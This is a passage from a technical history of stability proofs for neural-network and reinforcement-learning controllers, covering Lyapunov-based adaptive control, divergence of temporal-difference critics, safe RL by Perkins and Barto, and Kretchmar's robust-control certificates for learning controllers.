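This matters when someone wants to use the network for anything else. If an engineer freezes the weights, the theorem no longer applies. A trained network used as a model of the arm's friction may represent a mixture of friction, disturbance and drift. Bellomo, Naso and Babuška (2004), in *Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Fuzzy Control*, describe an inherent conflict between reducing the tracking error and identifying the plant, and say that the literature had not addressed it even for simple plants. Fuzzy controllers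 of this type also add up fixed functions with adjustable weights, so the theory is nearly the same. In parts of the approximation region that the arm never visits, the network gets no signal for correcting its weights.

### Training on the Lyapunov condition itself

Ssu-Hsin Yu and Anuradha Annaswamy used Lyapunov functions differently in *Neural Control for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*. Their plant is fully known but too difficult for the usual design methods. The designer chooses a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx and how fast it should fall, taking both from a linear design that works near the target. The network is trained before the controller runs. At each of many sampled states, the training procedure calculates how fast V would change under the network's output and penalises the network if V falls too slowly.

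On a plant with two state variables, they trained a network of 120 Gaussian neurons on 441 sampled states and checked it on 121 others. V fell everywhere except very close to the target. Under a linear controller, V rose in some areas further out. Because the network is trained directly for stability, it doesn't need an expert to imitate, and it doesn't have to be linear in its weights.

The method has two drawbacks. It needs the plant's equations, and a finite set of samples doesn't prove anything about the states between them. Yu and Annaswamy proved that if some continuous controller makes V fall throughout a region, then some network brings the state close to the target from nearby starting points. We still have to check whether a particular trained network does this.

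The same paper trains a second network to estimate an unknown plant parameter while the controller runs. The training data force each update to satisfy two inequalities from a stability proof. In simulation, the network brought the plant to its target for six values of the parameter. The extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator, diverged or left a lasting error for some of those values.

### What was neural about the proofs

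Romeo Ortega, an adaptive control theorist, thought that the neural part of this research added little. *Some remarks on adaptive neuro-fuzzy systems* (Ortega, 1995) argued that the stability results followed immediately from established adaptive control theory. Ortega thought that everyone in adaptive control knew this, but that the neural network community did not necessarily. The paper also objected that if only the outer weights learn, the network loses the power as a function approximator that was the reason for using it, a problem that adaptive control theorists had themselves tended to miss.

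The first point is right, because nothing in the derivation for fixed neurons depends on what φ is. Every step still holds if polynomials replace the neurons. French and colleagues make this kind of substitution, illustrating their theorem with Legendre polynomials and splines. Lewis and colleagues reply that their method is still more general than standard adaptive control, because one set of neurons works for every rigid arm, whereas standard adaptive control needs the exact form of the equations for each arm. This is a practical advantage, but a polynomial would have it too.

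The second complaint is that the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Sanner and Slotine's grid had 2,201 neurons for two state variables. With the same spacing and range, four state variables would need 4.8 million neurons, and the twelve of a six-joint arm would need about 10²⁰. A better arrangement of fixed neurons can't avoid this in general. Lewis and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Andrew Barron that the error of L fixed neurons with n inputs cannot, in the worst case, shrink faster than 1/L^(2/n). At that rate, making the error ten times smaller for the two-link arm, which has ten inputs, takes 100,000 times as many neurons.

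Lewis and colleagues offer several answers. One is to raise K, since the tracking error depends on εN/K, but the motor's lags limit how high K can go. Another is to split the network into smaller ones for separate parts of the dynamics. This helps a great deal because gravity, for instance, depends only on the joint angles, but it uses knowledge of the arm that the method was supposed to do without. The best answer is to train both layers, since Barron's limit then no longer applies. This also directly addresses Ortega's second complaint. Yet the two-layer proof treats the nonlinear effect of the inner weights as a disturbance. In the theorem, the better approximation only reduces εN, while the remainder adds extra terms to the bound.

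### Finer networks, worse performance

A designer who wants a smaller εN adds neurons, and by the theorem this should improve the tracking. French, Szepesvari and Rogers (2002), in *An asymptotic scaling analysis of LQ performance of an approximate adaptive control*, proved that adding neurons can instead worsen the performance of a standard design. They measured performance by a penalty on both tracking error and control effort, and this penalty grows without limit as the network becomes finer.

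A small example shows how this can happen. Let the plant be dx/dt = 2 + u, where the constant 2 is unknown. The network divides the line into cells with one weight each, the controller is u = −x − ŵ, and the weight of the current cell learns at the rate x. The state starts at x = 1, with all weights at zero. To move down through a cell, the controller must first learn a weight of at least 2 − x there, or the state rises again. This takes at least a second per cell, however narrow the cell is, because what the controller learns in one cell doesn't carry over to the next. With ten cells between 1 and 0.5, the state takes at least ten seconds to reach 0.5. With a thousand cells it takes more than a quarter of an hour, even though the unknown function is a single constant.

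Each of these loops is stable and has a Lyapunov function, V. The weight term in V grows with the number of cells, so V allows more error before the state settles. An undated University of Southampton project page, *Nonlinear Adaptive Control*, says that the structures that scale poorly unfortunately include some of the standard designs. French and colleagues reported in 1997 that, with a fixed learning speed, Sanner and Slotine's Gaussian networks have no performance bound that holds at every resolution. The sliding controller keeps those networks stable but does not solve this performance problem.

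One fairly simple remedy is for the controller to learn faster as the network gets finer, with the risks already described. Another is to use neurons of several sizes, so that wide ones learn the rough shape of f everywhere and narrow ones add detail. In the example, one weight shared by all the cells would learn the constant once. *A Performance Analysis of Two Approximate Adaptive Designs* (French, 2005) reports that both the design with several neuron sizes and projection scale well for a simple class of plants, and that the former can do better than projection if the cost function also penalises rapid changes in the control signal.

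French and colleagues also found that no finite network of a common type can guarantee stability when the designer doesn't know how fast f grows far from the target. For every learning speed, they could construct a plant and a starting point from which the state grows without bound. If the designer knows the growth rate but not a limit on the size of f, a network can stabilise the plant by adding neurons as the state moves outward and making the distant ones learn faster. A fixed robust controller would need that limit, so this is one of the few results from the period in which learning provably achieves something fixed feedback can't.

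The control signal was harder to predict. Cao and Hovakimyan (2007) compared a neural adaptive controller with an ideal version that doesn't have to learn, and bounded the difference in both the plant's output and its input, the control signal. They got these bounds by adding a low-pass filter to the controller. Their analysis also implies that the control signal's transient cannot be characterised in the conventional scheme, which lacks this filter.

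## 1994 to 2002: stability of controllers that learn from reward

The learning rules derived from stability proofs all used an error that the controller could measure immediately, such as a robot joint's distance from its desired angle. Reducing that error right away can be a mistake. In *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* (1998), Werbos gave the example of a fisherman with a monthly quota. After a small die-off of fish in the lake, the catch falls short, so the fisherman fishes harder. This meets the month's quota but leaves fewer fish for the next month, so the fisherman has to fish even harder. Each correction reduces that month's error, but eventually the fish die out.

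Reinforcement learning handles such problems by scoring the controller on the total reward it collects over time or, equivalently, the total cost it incurs. One design of this kind, the adaptive critic, uses two networks. The critic estimates J(x), the total future cost from state x. The action network chooses the input, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the critic's estimate for the next state. Werbos points out that this is the same architecture that Narendra and Parthasarathy used, with the critic's output in place of the squared tracking error. The most advanced adaptive controllers of the time had gone unstable on a simulated bioreactor, one of the benchmark problems in the 1990 book on neurocontrol. Werbos reports that adaptive critics and controllers that plan several steps ahead later solved this problem.

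### When the cost estimate is a Lyapunov function

Let U be the cost of one step, positive everywhere except at the target. The total future cost is the cost of this step plus the future cost from the next state, so

J(x(t+1)) − J(x(t)) = −U(t).

J is positive away from the target and falls at each step by that step's cost, so if it is finite, it is a Lyapunov function. Werbos saw critics as a way to compute Lyapunov functions for plants too complicated for anyone to derive one by hand.

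An estimate Ĵ that is still being learned doesn't have this property. Its temporal-difference error is

e = U(t) + Ĵ(x(t+1)) − Ĵ(x(t)),

so Ĵ changes by e − U at each step and falls only where e is smaller than U. Close to the target U is almost zero, and a small error is enough to make Ĵ rise. The weights are also changing, so Ĵ can rise even while the plant stands still. A proof for the learning loop needs a larger V that includes the weight errors, as in adaptive control.

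Discounting can remove the stability guarantee even when the critic is exactly right. Designers often multiply costs by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay, which makes the total easier to learn. Take the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with cost x² + u². Without discounting, the best controller is u = −1.62x, which shrinks the state to 38% of its size at each step. With γ = 0.2, the best controller is u = −0.62x, and the state grows by 38% at each step. This growth adds little to the total cost because discounting shrinks later costs faster than the growing state raises them. Werbos describes a common practice of starting with heavy discounting and gradually removing it. That helps the critic converge, but the early controllers may be unstable.

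### Linear plants with quadratic cost

*Adaptive linear quadratic control using policy iteration* (Bradtke, Ydstie and Barto, 1994) gave the first convergence proof for this kind of learning on a problem with continuous states and inputs. The method learns Q(x, u), the cost of applying input u in state x and following the current controller afterwards. For a linear plant with quadratic cost, Q is a quadratic function of x and u, so the learner can fit its coefficients by least squares without a model of the plant. After N steps, the learner switches to the controller that picks the u with the lowest Q, then starts fitting again.

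Without discounting, an exact fit keeps the loop stable because the old controller's cost, J, is a Lyapunov function for the new controller. Under the old controller, U plus J at the next state equals J(x). The new controller minimises this sum, so the sum is at most J(x), and J falls by at least U at each step.

Bradtke's *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation* sets out the theorem's three main conditions. The input must be able to steer every part of the state, the first controller must stabilise the plant, and the learner must add an exploration signal that is strongly persistently exciting.

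The plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) shows how learning can fail when the initial controller does not stabilise the plant. With no control, the state doubles at each step and the true future cost is infinite. But the equation for J still has a solution, −x²/3, and least squares would find it. A sum of positive costs cannot be negative, but the fitting procedure does not exclude negative solutions. The controller that looks best under this estimate is u = x, which triples the state at each step. Further rounds settle on u = 0.62x, which multiplies the state by 2.6 at each step.

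Exploration is necessary because the state determines the input under u = −kx, so the data can't separate their effects. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the conflict between exploration and stability to Feldbaum's 1960 work on "dual control", in which the controller has to probe the plant for information, but cautiously enough to keep it stable.

Bradtke tested the method on a simulated flexible beam with 20 state variables and one actuator, so Q had 231 coefficients. The learner changed its controller every 500 steps, and after eight changes the controller matched the optimal one to within the computer's rounding error. The exploration signal was ordinary random noise, which worked even though it does not strictly meet the theorem's condition. The theorem guarantees that a suitable N exists but does not give its value. The simulated beam also had no disturbances and had exactly the form the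 learner assumed.

Standard Q-learning skips the intermediate controllers and learns the optimal Q directly. Bradtke showed that this can fail on the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with cost x² + u² and γ = 0.9. The learning rule has two fixed points. One gives the optimal controller, and the other gives u = 1.7x, which multiplies the state by 2.7 at each step. In experiments, the learner converged to whichever solution it started near.

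### Divergence with nothing to learn

A critic can also diverge when the controller is fixed and every cost is zero. In a two-state example due to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, the critic has a single weight w. It estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w, so w = 0 is exactly right. The first state always leads to the second. Temporal-difference learning moves the first estimate towards its target, which is γ times the second. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, an update at the first state gives

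w ← w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w.

Raising the first estimate raises its target even more, because both depend on w. If the critic learns only at the first state, w grows by 8% per update, or about 2,200-fold over 100 updates. A smaller step size slows this growth but does not stop it.

Learning at the second state too fixes the problem in this case. Suppose the second state leads back to the first half the time and otherwise to itself. An update at the second state multiplies w by 0.78 when the plant returns to the first state and by 0.96 when it stays. If the critic learns from every step the plant takes, w shrinks by about 7% a step on average.

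In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that this holds in general for critics that are linear in their weights and learn along a single endless run of the system. In the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so its estimates are no larger on average, and discounting makes the targets smaller still.

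The theorem applies only when the controller is fixed and the critic's training data contains states in the same proportions as the controller visits them. It doesn't cover a critic whose controller is improving, or one trained on recordings of an earlier controller. Training the critic more often on rare, dangerous states, as a cautious engineer might, would also break the theorem's condition. The theorem also doesn't cover networks whose inner weights are trained.

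Leemon Baird had published other examples of divergence in 1995 and proposed a remedy. Ordinary temporal-difference learning treats the target as fixed, although the target depends on the same weights as the prediction. Baird's method instead descends the full gradient of the squared error, which accounts for this dependence. In the two-state example, the error is 0.8w and the full-gradient rule multiplies w by 0.936 at each update, so w shrinks toward zero even if the critic learns only at the first state.

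### Werbos's two tests

Werbos wanted to use a critic to build a universal controller for linear adaptive control. It would stabilise any plant that some fixed controller could stabilise, even if the sign of the gain was unknown or the zeros were unstable. As a first step, he asked whether the critic's learning was stable while the controller and the plant model stayed fixed.

For a linear plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) with quadratic cost, the critic is Ĵ = xᵀCx. Let M be the difference between C and the correct matrix. Werbos called a learning rule quadratically unconditionally stable, or q-stable, if some positive definite quadratic function of M never increases, whatever states the critic learns from. An adversary may choose the transitions and their order, but each transition must obey the plant's equation.

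Basic temporal-difference learning, which Werbos treated as a case of a method called heuristic dynamic programming (HDP), fails this test. Writing x′ for the next state, its error obeys

dM/dt = (x′ᵀMx′ − xᵀMx) xxᵀ.

Suppose the plant takes (x₁, x₂) to (3x₂, 0), so it reaches zero within two steps from any start. The adversary shows the critic only the step from (1, 1) to (3, 0). If every entry of M is m, the critic is wrong by 4m at the first state and by 9m at the second, so every entry grows at the rate 5m. This reproduces the two-state example in a very stable linear plant. Werbos proved that HDP is q-stable only for exceptional plants, essentially those whose matrix A is symmetric.

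The full-gradient version obeys

dM/dt = −(x′ᵀMx′ − xᵀMx)(x′x′ᵀ − xxᵀ).

Half the sum of the squared entries of M then changes at the rate −(x′ᵀMx′ − xᵀMx)², which is never positive. The rule is q-stable, but with noise in the plant it almost always converges to the wrong answer. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, and a penalty of 1 follows B and none follows C. The correct estimates are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The full-gradient rule settles on 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, however much data it gets. It treats every difference between successive estimates as error, including differences due to chance, so it pulls the estimates for B and C towards each other.

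Werbos applied both tests to HDP and two related methods. Dual heuristic programming (DHP) learns the slope of J, and globalised DHP (GDHP) trains an estimate of J to have the right slope.

| Learning rule | Right answer under noise | q-stable without noise |
|---|---|---|
| HDP, DHP, GDHP | yes | only for exceptional plants |
| Full-gradient versions of these | almost never | yes |
| HDP2, two independent samples of the next state | yes | yes |
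| HDP0, gradient from the predicted next state | yes | yes |

HDP2 is Baird's idea of drawing two possible next states from a model, using one to compute the error and the other to compute the gradient, so that chance differences cancel on average. Danil Prokhorov had tried it and found that it converged very slowly because the two samples add to the noise. Werbos recommended HDP0, which computes the error from the observed next state and the gradient from a model's prediction of the average next state. HDP0 is less noisy but relies on the model. Its proof of q-stability does not hold exactly when there is noise, and Werbos only conjectured that this would do little harm.

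Werbos admitted that q-stability is far stricter than practice requires, since no animal has to learn from inputs designed to confuse it. The analysis also assumed vanishingly small learning steps and a fixed controller. In a working adaptive critic, the plant, the model, the critic and the action network all change together, and Werbos left the stability of that whole system to others. Landelius had already proved whole-system stability for linear plants, using a way of fitting the critic that required more computation. Werbos rejected this method as a solution because it violated the limits on computation in a brain-like parallel network, but an engineer who only wanted a stable controller would have had little reason to reject it.

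### Making every available action safe

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave stability guarantees that do not depend on whether the learning converges. The designer supplies a function L that is positive outside a target set, and restricts the learner to actions that either lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ or bring the state into the target set. If the state stayed outside the set for L₀/Δ steps, where L₀ is the starting value of L, then L would fall to zero or below, which is impossible outside the set. The plant therefore reaches the target within a known number of steps, and L never exceeds its starting value on the way. Both guarantees hold even if the learner is badly trained or chooses at random.

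A second theorem covers plants with noise. If L has an upper limit and, at each step, has at least a fixed positive probability of falling by Δ, the plant reaches the target with probability 1, but not within any guaranteed time.

Their main test was a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging at rest to balancing upright. The motor's torque u was at most 0.225, while gravity's torque peaked at 1, so the learner had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. With θ measured from upright, the pendulum's energy is 1 + cos θ + ½(dθ/dt)², which is 0 at the start. When the energy is exactly 2, the pendulum coasts to the top without further torque. L is 2 minus the energy. The energy changes at the rate u × dθ/dt, so pushing in the direction of motion always increases it.

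The safest learner chose once a second between pushing this way at full strength and at half strength. Both options used less torque near the angles where the push would otherwise hold the pendulum still against gravity. Perkins and Barto compared it with three freer learners, in 25 runs each of 20,000 learning trials. They tested each learner after every trial with exploration switched off, and stopped a trial after 900 seconds:

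| Actions available | First 10 tests that reached the top | Mean time, first 10 tests (s) | Mean time, last 1,000 tests (s) | Longest test (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only energy-raising pushes | 100% | 25.4 | 21.0 | 35.2 |
| Energy-raising pushes and constant torques | 96% | 70.7 | 19.8 | over 900 |
| Constant torques, coasting once energy is 2 | 82% | 222 | 19.5 | over 900 |
| Constant torques and a balancing controller | 50% | 584 | 18.7 | over 900 |

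A controller that always pushed at full strength, with no learning, took 24.8 seconds. The restricted learner improved on this by 15% and never failed, but it ended up 12% slower than the least restricted learner. The fastest policies sometimes push against the motion to turn the pendulum round sooner. The restriction forbids this because it briefly lowers the pendulum's energy.

The second learner had the safe actions but did not have to use them. During learning it chose its actions at random 10% of the time, so the second theorem applied, and its longest learning trial took 81 seconds. When the random choices were switched off, the theorem no longer applied, and in some tests the learner never reached the top. As with the frozen gain in the scalar example, the guarantee held only while the controller was learning.

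The restriction mattered even more on a simulated robot arm with three joints. Perkins and Barto took L from a standard controller for the arm, and let that controller take over whenever the learner's choice would not lower L fast enough. They measured performance by a penalty that combined distance from the target with motor effort. The standard controller alone scored 434, while the restricted learner reached 320 and the unrestricted one 284. But the highest penalty in a single test was 2,412 with the restriction and 244,510 without it. Random disturbances to the joints made little difference to this pattern.

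These results are better than those of the 1990s neurocontrol theorems because safety doesn't depend on how well a network approximates anything. However, someone has to supply L and actions known to lower it. For the pendulum, L came from textbook physics, and for the arm, from a controller that cancels the arm's dynamics using an exact model. Perkins and Barto conceded that with such a model the learning could be done in simulation, where a failure harms nothing. Learning on the real plant is most useful when the plant is partly unknown, but then a designer cannot be sure that an action lowers L. Perkins and Barto conjectured that their method would still work if a single L were valid for every plant in a known class. Robust control theorists look for functions of this kind.

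## 1994 to 2007: robust control applied to neural controllers

Robust control means designing controllers that stay stable for every plant in a stated set around the designer's model. The designer splits the loop into a part with known equations and a block about which only a few facts are known, such as how strongly it can amplify a signal. A proof that uses only those facts holds for every block that fits them. Engineers developed the method for plants they could not model exactly, but in the 1990s some of them put a neural network in place of the unknown block. They knew the network's equations but ignored most of them because they were too complicated to analyse.

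According to Kretchmar's 2000 doctoral thesis at Colorado State University, *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, Bass and Lee took this step in 1994. Their network learned only the difference between the plant and a linear model of it, and they treated the network as uncertainty when they designed the controller. A proof of this kind doesn't depend on how well the network approximates anything, so it doesn't need the bounds that Lewis and colleagues had to assume for the ideal weights and approximation errors.

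### Small gain and sector bounds

The gain of a block is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a signal, measured over the whole run. The small-gain theorem, which dates from the 1960s, guarantees that a loop of two stable blocks is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. If one block can double a signal and the other can multiply it by five, a disturbance may grow tenfold on each pass around the loop.

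Consider the plant

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t),

controlled by a network with a single neuron, u = −w₂ tanh(w₁x), where both weights are positive. A constant input of 1 brings this plant to x = 2, and no other input gets a larger response for its size, so the plant's gain is 2. The network's gain is w₁w₂, since tanh never enlarges its input. Small gain therefore proves stability when w₁w₂ is below 0.5.

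The limit is this low because the theorem has to cover every block with the same gain. One of these is u = +0.5x, which would keep x constant for ever. A network with positive weights can't push in that direction. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so tanh(w₁x) always lies between 0 and w₁x. Engineers call this a sector bound. With it, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = (0.5 − γw₁w₂)x(t),

where γ is some number between 0 and 1 that may differ at every step. If w₁w₂ is below 1.5, the factor in brackets stays between −1 and 1, and the state shrinks at every step.

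No better test could raise this limit. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, for instance, the state ends up alternating between about 1.03 and −1.03. Engineers call the small-gain test conservative because it rejects every product from 0.5 to 1.5, although all these loops are stable. Losing that range would matter little here, because a product of 0.5 already cancels a small deviation in a single step, but a designer can't count on that for other plants.

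The weights in this example can change between steps. As long as their product never exceeds 1.2, each step reduces the state to at most 70% of its previous size.

The sector bound also includes γ = 0, which amounts to disconnecting the network, so the rest of the loop has to be stable without it. For the unstable plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), no weights pass the test. This result is correct, because the network's output never exceeds w₂, and the state grows without bound from any start beyond 5w₂. The designer can instead prove stability only for a limited region, where γ stays well above zero, or use an existing controller to stabilise the plant while the network adds a correction to that controller's output.

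### Letting a solver find the proof

The sector argument takes a few lines for a loop with one state variable and one neuron. For larger loops, engineers turn the search for a proof into a linear matrix inequality. The task is then to find numbers that make a symmetric matrix negative definite, where the matrix depends linearly on those numbers. The solutions form a convex set, so a computer can efficiently find one or establish that none exists.

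The example shows what the unknowns do. Take w₁ = w₂ = 1, write φ for tanh x, and let V = x². In one step V changes by (0.5x − φ)² − x². The sector bound gives φ(x − φ) ≥ 0, so adding a positive multiple λ of this product can only increase the expression. With λ = 2 the sum is

−0.75x² + xφ − φ²,

which is negative unless x and φ are both zero. V therefore falls at every step. The number λ is the unknown that the solver looks for. If one keeps w₁ = 1 and raises w₂, a suitable λ exists exactly as long as w₂ is below 1.5.

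The inequality φ(x − φ) ≥ 0 is a simple case of an integral quadratic constraint, which requires a quadratic expression in a block's input and output to have a nonnegative total over the whole run. Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer published the general stability theorem in 1997. Roughly, the loop is stable if the known linear part satisfies the opposite inequality, with some margin, at every frequency. Small gain and sector bounds are special cases.

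The practical advantage is that engineers can combine constraints. They have a library of constraints already derived for many kinds of block, including gains that change slowly and odd functions with bounded slope, such as tanh. They choose the ones they need, and the solver computes how much weight to give each. Kretchmar advises against deriving new constraints, which takes specialist training.

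### NLq theory

In Leuven, Johan Suykens, Joos Vandewalle and Bart De Moor used similar tools to build a general theory of neural control loops. Their theory covers NLq systems, which pass their state through q layers at each time step. Each layer multiplies the signals by a matrix and then applies functions that satisfy a sector condition. Suykens and Vandewalle (1995) pointed out in *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks* that multilayer recurrent networks have this form. These networks feed some of their outputs back as inputs, so they have a memory.

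In *NLq Theory*, Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1996) set out a control framework in which one network models the plant and another controls it, and the two networks together form a single NLq system. The resulting proof applies to the modeled plant, and it extends to the real plant only if the designer has also included the difference between the model and the real plant.

Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), in *NLq theory*, list diagonal scaling among their stability conditions. Suppose a network has two neurons, the second of which feeds the first:

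x₁(t+1) = tanh(0.5x₁ + 2x₂), x₂(t+1) = tanh(0.5x₂).

The matrix of weights has a gain of 2.12, so the small-gain test fails. But the gain depends on the units, and each neuron can have its own. Counting the second neuron's signal ten times as heavily reduces the weight of 2 to 0.2 and the gain to 0.61. The sector bound applies to each neuron separately, so it still holds in the new units, and the network is stable. A solver can search for the best units.

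The group also built the stability condition into training by modifying Narendra's method of backpropagating errors through a dynamic system, so that every set of weights the training reached gave a stable loop. *Artificial Neural Networks for Modelling and Control of Non-Linear Systems*, by Suykens, Vandewalle and Moor, includes the control of chaotic systems among its examples. This stability guarantee is the right one for a network that an engineer trains in simulation and then freezes. Kretchmar objected that it doesn't cover a network that keeps learning while it controls the plant.

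### Stable at every setting, unstable in between

Kretchmar calls a loop statically stable if it is stable with the weights held fixed, and dynamically stable if it stays stable while they change. The sector test proves both when the loop has one state variable, as in the tanh example, but a loop with two can be stable at every fixed setting of the weights and still become unstable as they change.

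Let the plant be y(t+1) = 1.5y(t) + u(t), with a sensor that reports one step late. An existing controller applies −0.75y(t−1), and a learner adds −c·y(t−1), where c is its only weight. The loop is then

y(t+1) = 1.5y(t) − (0.75 + c)y(t−1),

which is stable for every fixed c between −0.25 and 0.25. Suppose the learner holds c at 0.2 for three steps, then at −0.2 for three steps, and repeats this. Both values are safe when fixed, but the deviation now grows by about 10% in each cycle of six steps. After 300 steps it is roughly 145 times as large as at the start.

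Testing the new weights after every update would not reveal the problem, because every test would pass. A single Lyapunov function that decreases for all the weights in a range rules the problem out. In this loop, such a function exists if c stays between −0.125 and 0.125. This range is half as wide as the static one, but c can change arbitrarily within it. If the learner is also guaranteed to change c slowly, the solver can often certify a wider range.

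### Learning inside a certified box

Kretchmar used this idea to let a reinforcement learner adjust a running controller. *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (Kretchmar, Young and colleagues, 2001) presented the method in a control journal. An ordinary controller stabilises the plant, and a small network adds a correction to its output. An adaptive critic guides the network's training. The critic changes only the network's weights and sends no signal to the plant, so the stability proof can leave it out. Kretchmar built the critic as a simple look-up table, which learned more reliably.

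The procedure alternates between two phases. In the first, the computer gives each weight a margin proportional to its size and uses a solver to test whether the loop is stable for all weights within these margins. It doubles or halves all the margins together until it has one set that passes and one that fails, then narrows the gap between them. The margins that pass define a box around the current weights. In the second phase, the network learns freely until an update would take a weight outside the box. The computer then calculates a new box around the current weights.

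If the weights move towards values that would destabilise the loop, the boxes shrink and learning eventually stops. Otherwise, the boxes don't affect what the network learns. Their shape only determines how often the solver has to run, and each run is slow.

The designer can use any learning rule that keeps the weights inside a box and respects any limit the certificate assumes on how fast they change. In the work of Sanner and Slotine or of Lewis and colleagues, the proof determined the learning rule. Kretchmar's certificate also covers weights that don't change, so learning can stop at any moment and the frozen controller is stable. The scalar learner with dk/dt = g x² was not guaranteed to be stable if frozen at an arbitrary moment.

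The earlier Lyapunov proofs also covered networks that were learning, so Kretchmar claims too much in describing the method as the first with guaranteed stability during training. Its new contribution was a guarantee that didn't depend on the form of the learning rule, obtained with tools that can also allow for errors in the plant model.

The guarantee is also slightly narrower than the thesis suggests. Kretchmar treats the union of the boxes as the safe region, but the proof covers only movement within a box and a finite number of moves between boxes, because each box may need its own Lyapunov function. In the loop with the late sensor, c = 0.2 and c = −0.2 each lie at the centre of a certified box, yet alternating between them makes the loop unstable. A learner that takes small steps is unlikely to cross several boxes every three steps, but the procedure does not prevent it from moving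 back and forth.

The software was a more serious gap. Kretchmar used two stability tests. The first, based on integral quadratic constraints, is valid for networks that are learning, but its software was slow and existed only as an unsupported trial version. The second calculates μ, which measures how close the loop is to instability for uncertainty of a given structure. Values below 1 count as stable. The commercial version of this test assumed that the uncertain parts were linear and unchanging, an assumption that a learning network violates. Kretchmar acknowledged this and conceded that unstable loops could pass the test, but used it as a good indicator in practice.

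### Four simulated plants

Kretchmar tried the method on four simulated plants and measured the squared tracking error:

| Plant | Existing controller | Error without the network | Error with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable positioning | deliberately weak | 33.20 | 11.73 | 65% |
| Mass on a spring | deliberately weak | 246.6 | 76.3 | 69% |
| Distillation column | robust design | 0.286 | 0.243 | 15% |
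| Heating coil | well tuned | 0.526 | 0.518 | 1.5% |

The first two results mainly show that the existing controllers left room for improvement. Kretchmar notes that raising the existing controller's gain from 0.1 to 1 would have been optimal for the positioning task. On the heating coil, the network improved control only when its inputs included the water flow and two temperatures. A version given only the tracking error did slightly worse than the ordinary controller alone.

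The mass on a spring gives the clearest comparison of learning with and without the constraint. Kretchmar trained the network three times, once with each stability test and once with neither. All three runs ended with similar weights and performance. During training, however, the unconstrained run produced a controller that sent the mass into a large, sustained oscillation. Those weights failed both tests, with μ at 1.3.

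The distillation column is the most realistic test. Two flows control the concentrations of two chemicals, and the column reacts about 140 times as strongly when the flows change in opposite directions as when they change together. A textbook solution inverts the model so that each command affects only one concentration. This gave an error of 0.019 on the model. Kretchmar then simulated a "real" column with one flow 20% stronger than in the model and the other 20% weaker, and the error rose to 0.646.

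This happens because inverting the model requires two large flow changes that nearly cancel, and the 20% errors spoil the cancellation. A command to raise the first concentration therefore initially pushes it about 15 times too hard, and pushes the second concentration, which should not move, even harder. In the simulation, the change in each concentration peaked at more than six times the requested change.

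A robust controller designed for errors of this size had an error of 0.257 on the model, much worse than the inverse, but nearly the same error, 0.286, on the "real" column. The network then recovered some of the lost performance by learning on that column. Its final weights had a μ of 0.22. Without the constraint, training passed through unstable controllers, one with a μ of 1.2. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, a later talk by Anderson, Young and colleagues, reported that the unconstrained learner eventually performed as well as the constrained one.

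The constraint therefore seems not to have reduced final performance in these tests, and it kept the learner away from dangerous controllers. But Kretchmar reports single training runs and says the tests were meant to show that the method could be applied, not to compare it systematically with other methods. For the column, the certificate came from the μ test, so the guarantee was not strict. The training also took 500,000 simulated seconds, or nearly six days of operation, for a 15% improvement.

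The group built a heating system in the laboratory to try the method on real equipment, but in their talk Anderson and colleagues still listed applying the learner to it as current work. Anderson, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the approach to recurrent networks, which have a memory. They had explained in the talk that they wanted this because a plant's sensors often don't measure its full state, and a recurrent network can learn to reconstruct what is missing.

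### What held the method back

The networks in the thesis had between three and ten hidden neurons. Every neuron and every weight that changes adds an uncertain block to the solver's problem, and the solver has to run again for each new box. Kretchmar also left most of the distillation column's state out of the network's inputs, because the column and its controller together had twelve state variables. A network and look-up table covering all twelve would have needed too much memory and training.

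Network size remains a limit. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, explain that networks for control are often much smaller than those in other fields because training them with a guarantee often relies on semidefinite programs, the class of problems that includes linear matrix inequalities. These programs become intractable when the network has many parameters. Newer verifiers have eased this limit, but mostly for networks that are checked after training, when their weights are fixed.

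Conservatism has proved easier to reduce. For inputs between −1 and 1, tanh x is never less than 76% of x, so a test can use a much narrower sector when the inputs are known to stay in this range. Newton and Papachristodoulou point out that many recent training methods still use the full sector from 0 to 1. They propose changing the neuron instead, replacing tanh x with 4x/(x² + 4). This function satisfies an exact polynomial equation, so a solver that works with polynomials can use the neuron itself rather than a looser class of functions that contains it. The drawback is that the neuron's output peaks at x = 2 and then declines. At x = 10 it is 0.38, so the neuron responds less to a large deviation than to a moderate one.

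Newton and Papachristodoulou used the same approach to find stabilising networks for several simulated nonlinear plants, some with noise or uncertain parameters. Earlier methods required the plant to be linear except for parts that satisfied a sector condition.

All of these certificates need a model of the plant and a limit on the model's error. If the model is accurate, a conventional controller designed for it leaves little to learn, as happened with the heating coil. Learning is useful when the real plant differs from the model, but the certificate holds only if the difference is within the assumed limit. The distillation column was certain to meet this condition, because Kretchmar had constructed the "real" column to lie within the 20% that the robust controller allowed for.

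## 1990 to 2010: what factories and car makers adopted and rejected

Kretchmar's distillation column was a simulation. By 1999, neural networks were in use in dozens of real chemical plants, refineries and food factories, but few of them kept learning during operation. Engineers trained most of them on recorded data, fixed their weights, and used them as plant models inside another kind of controller.

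### Networks inside predictive controllers

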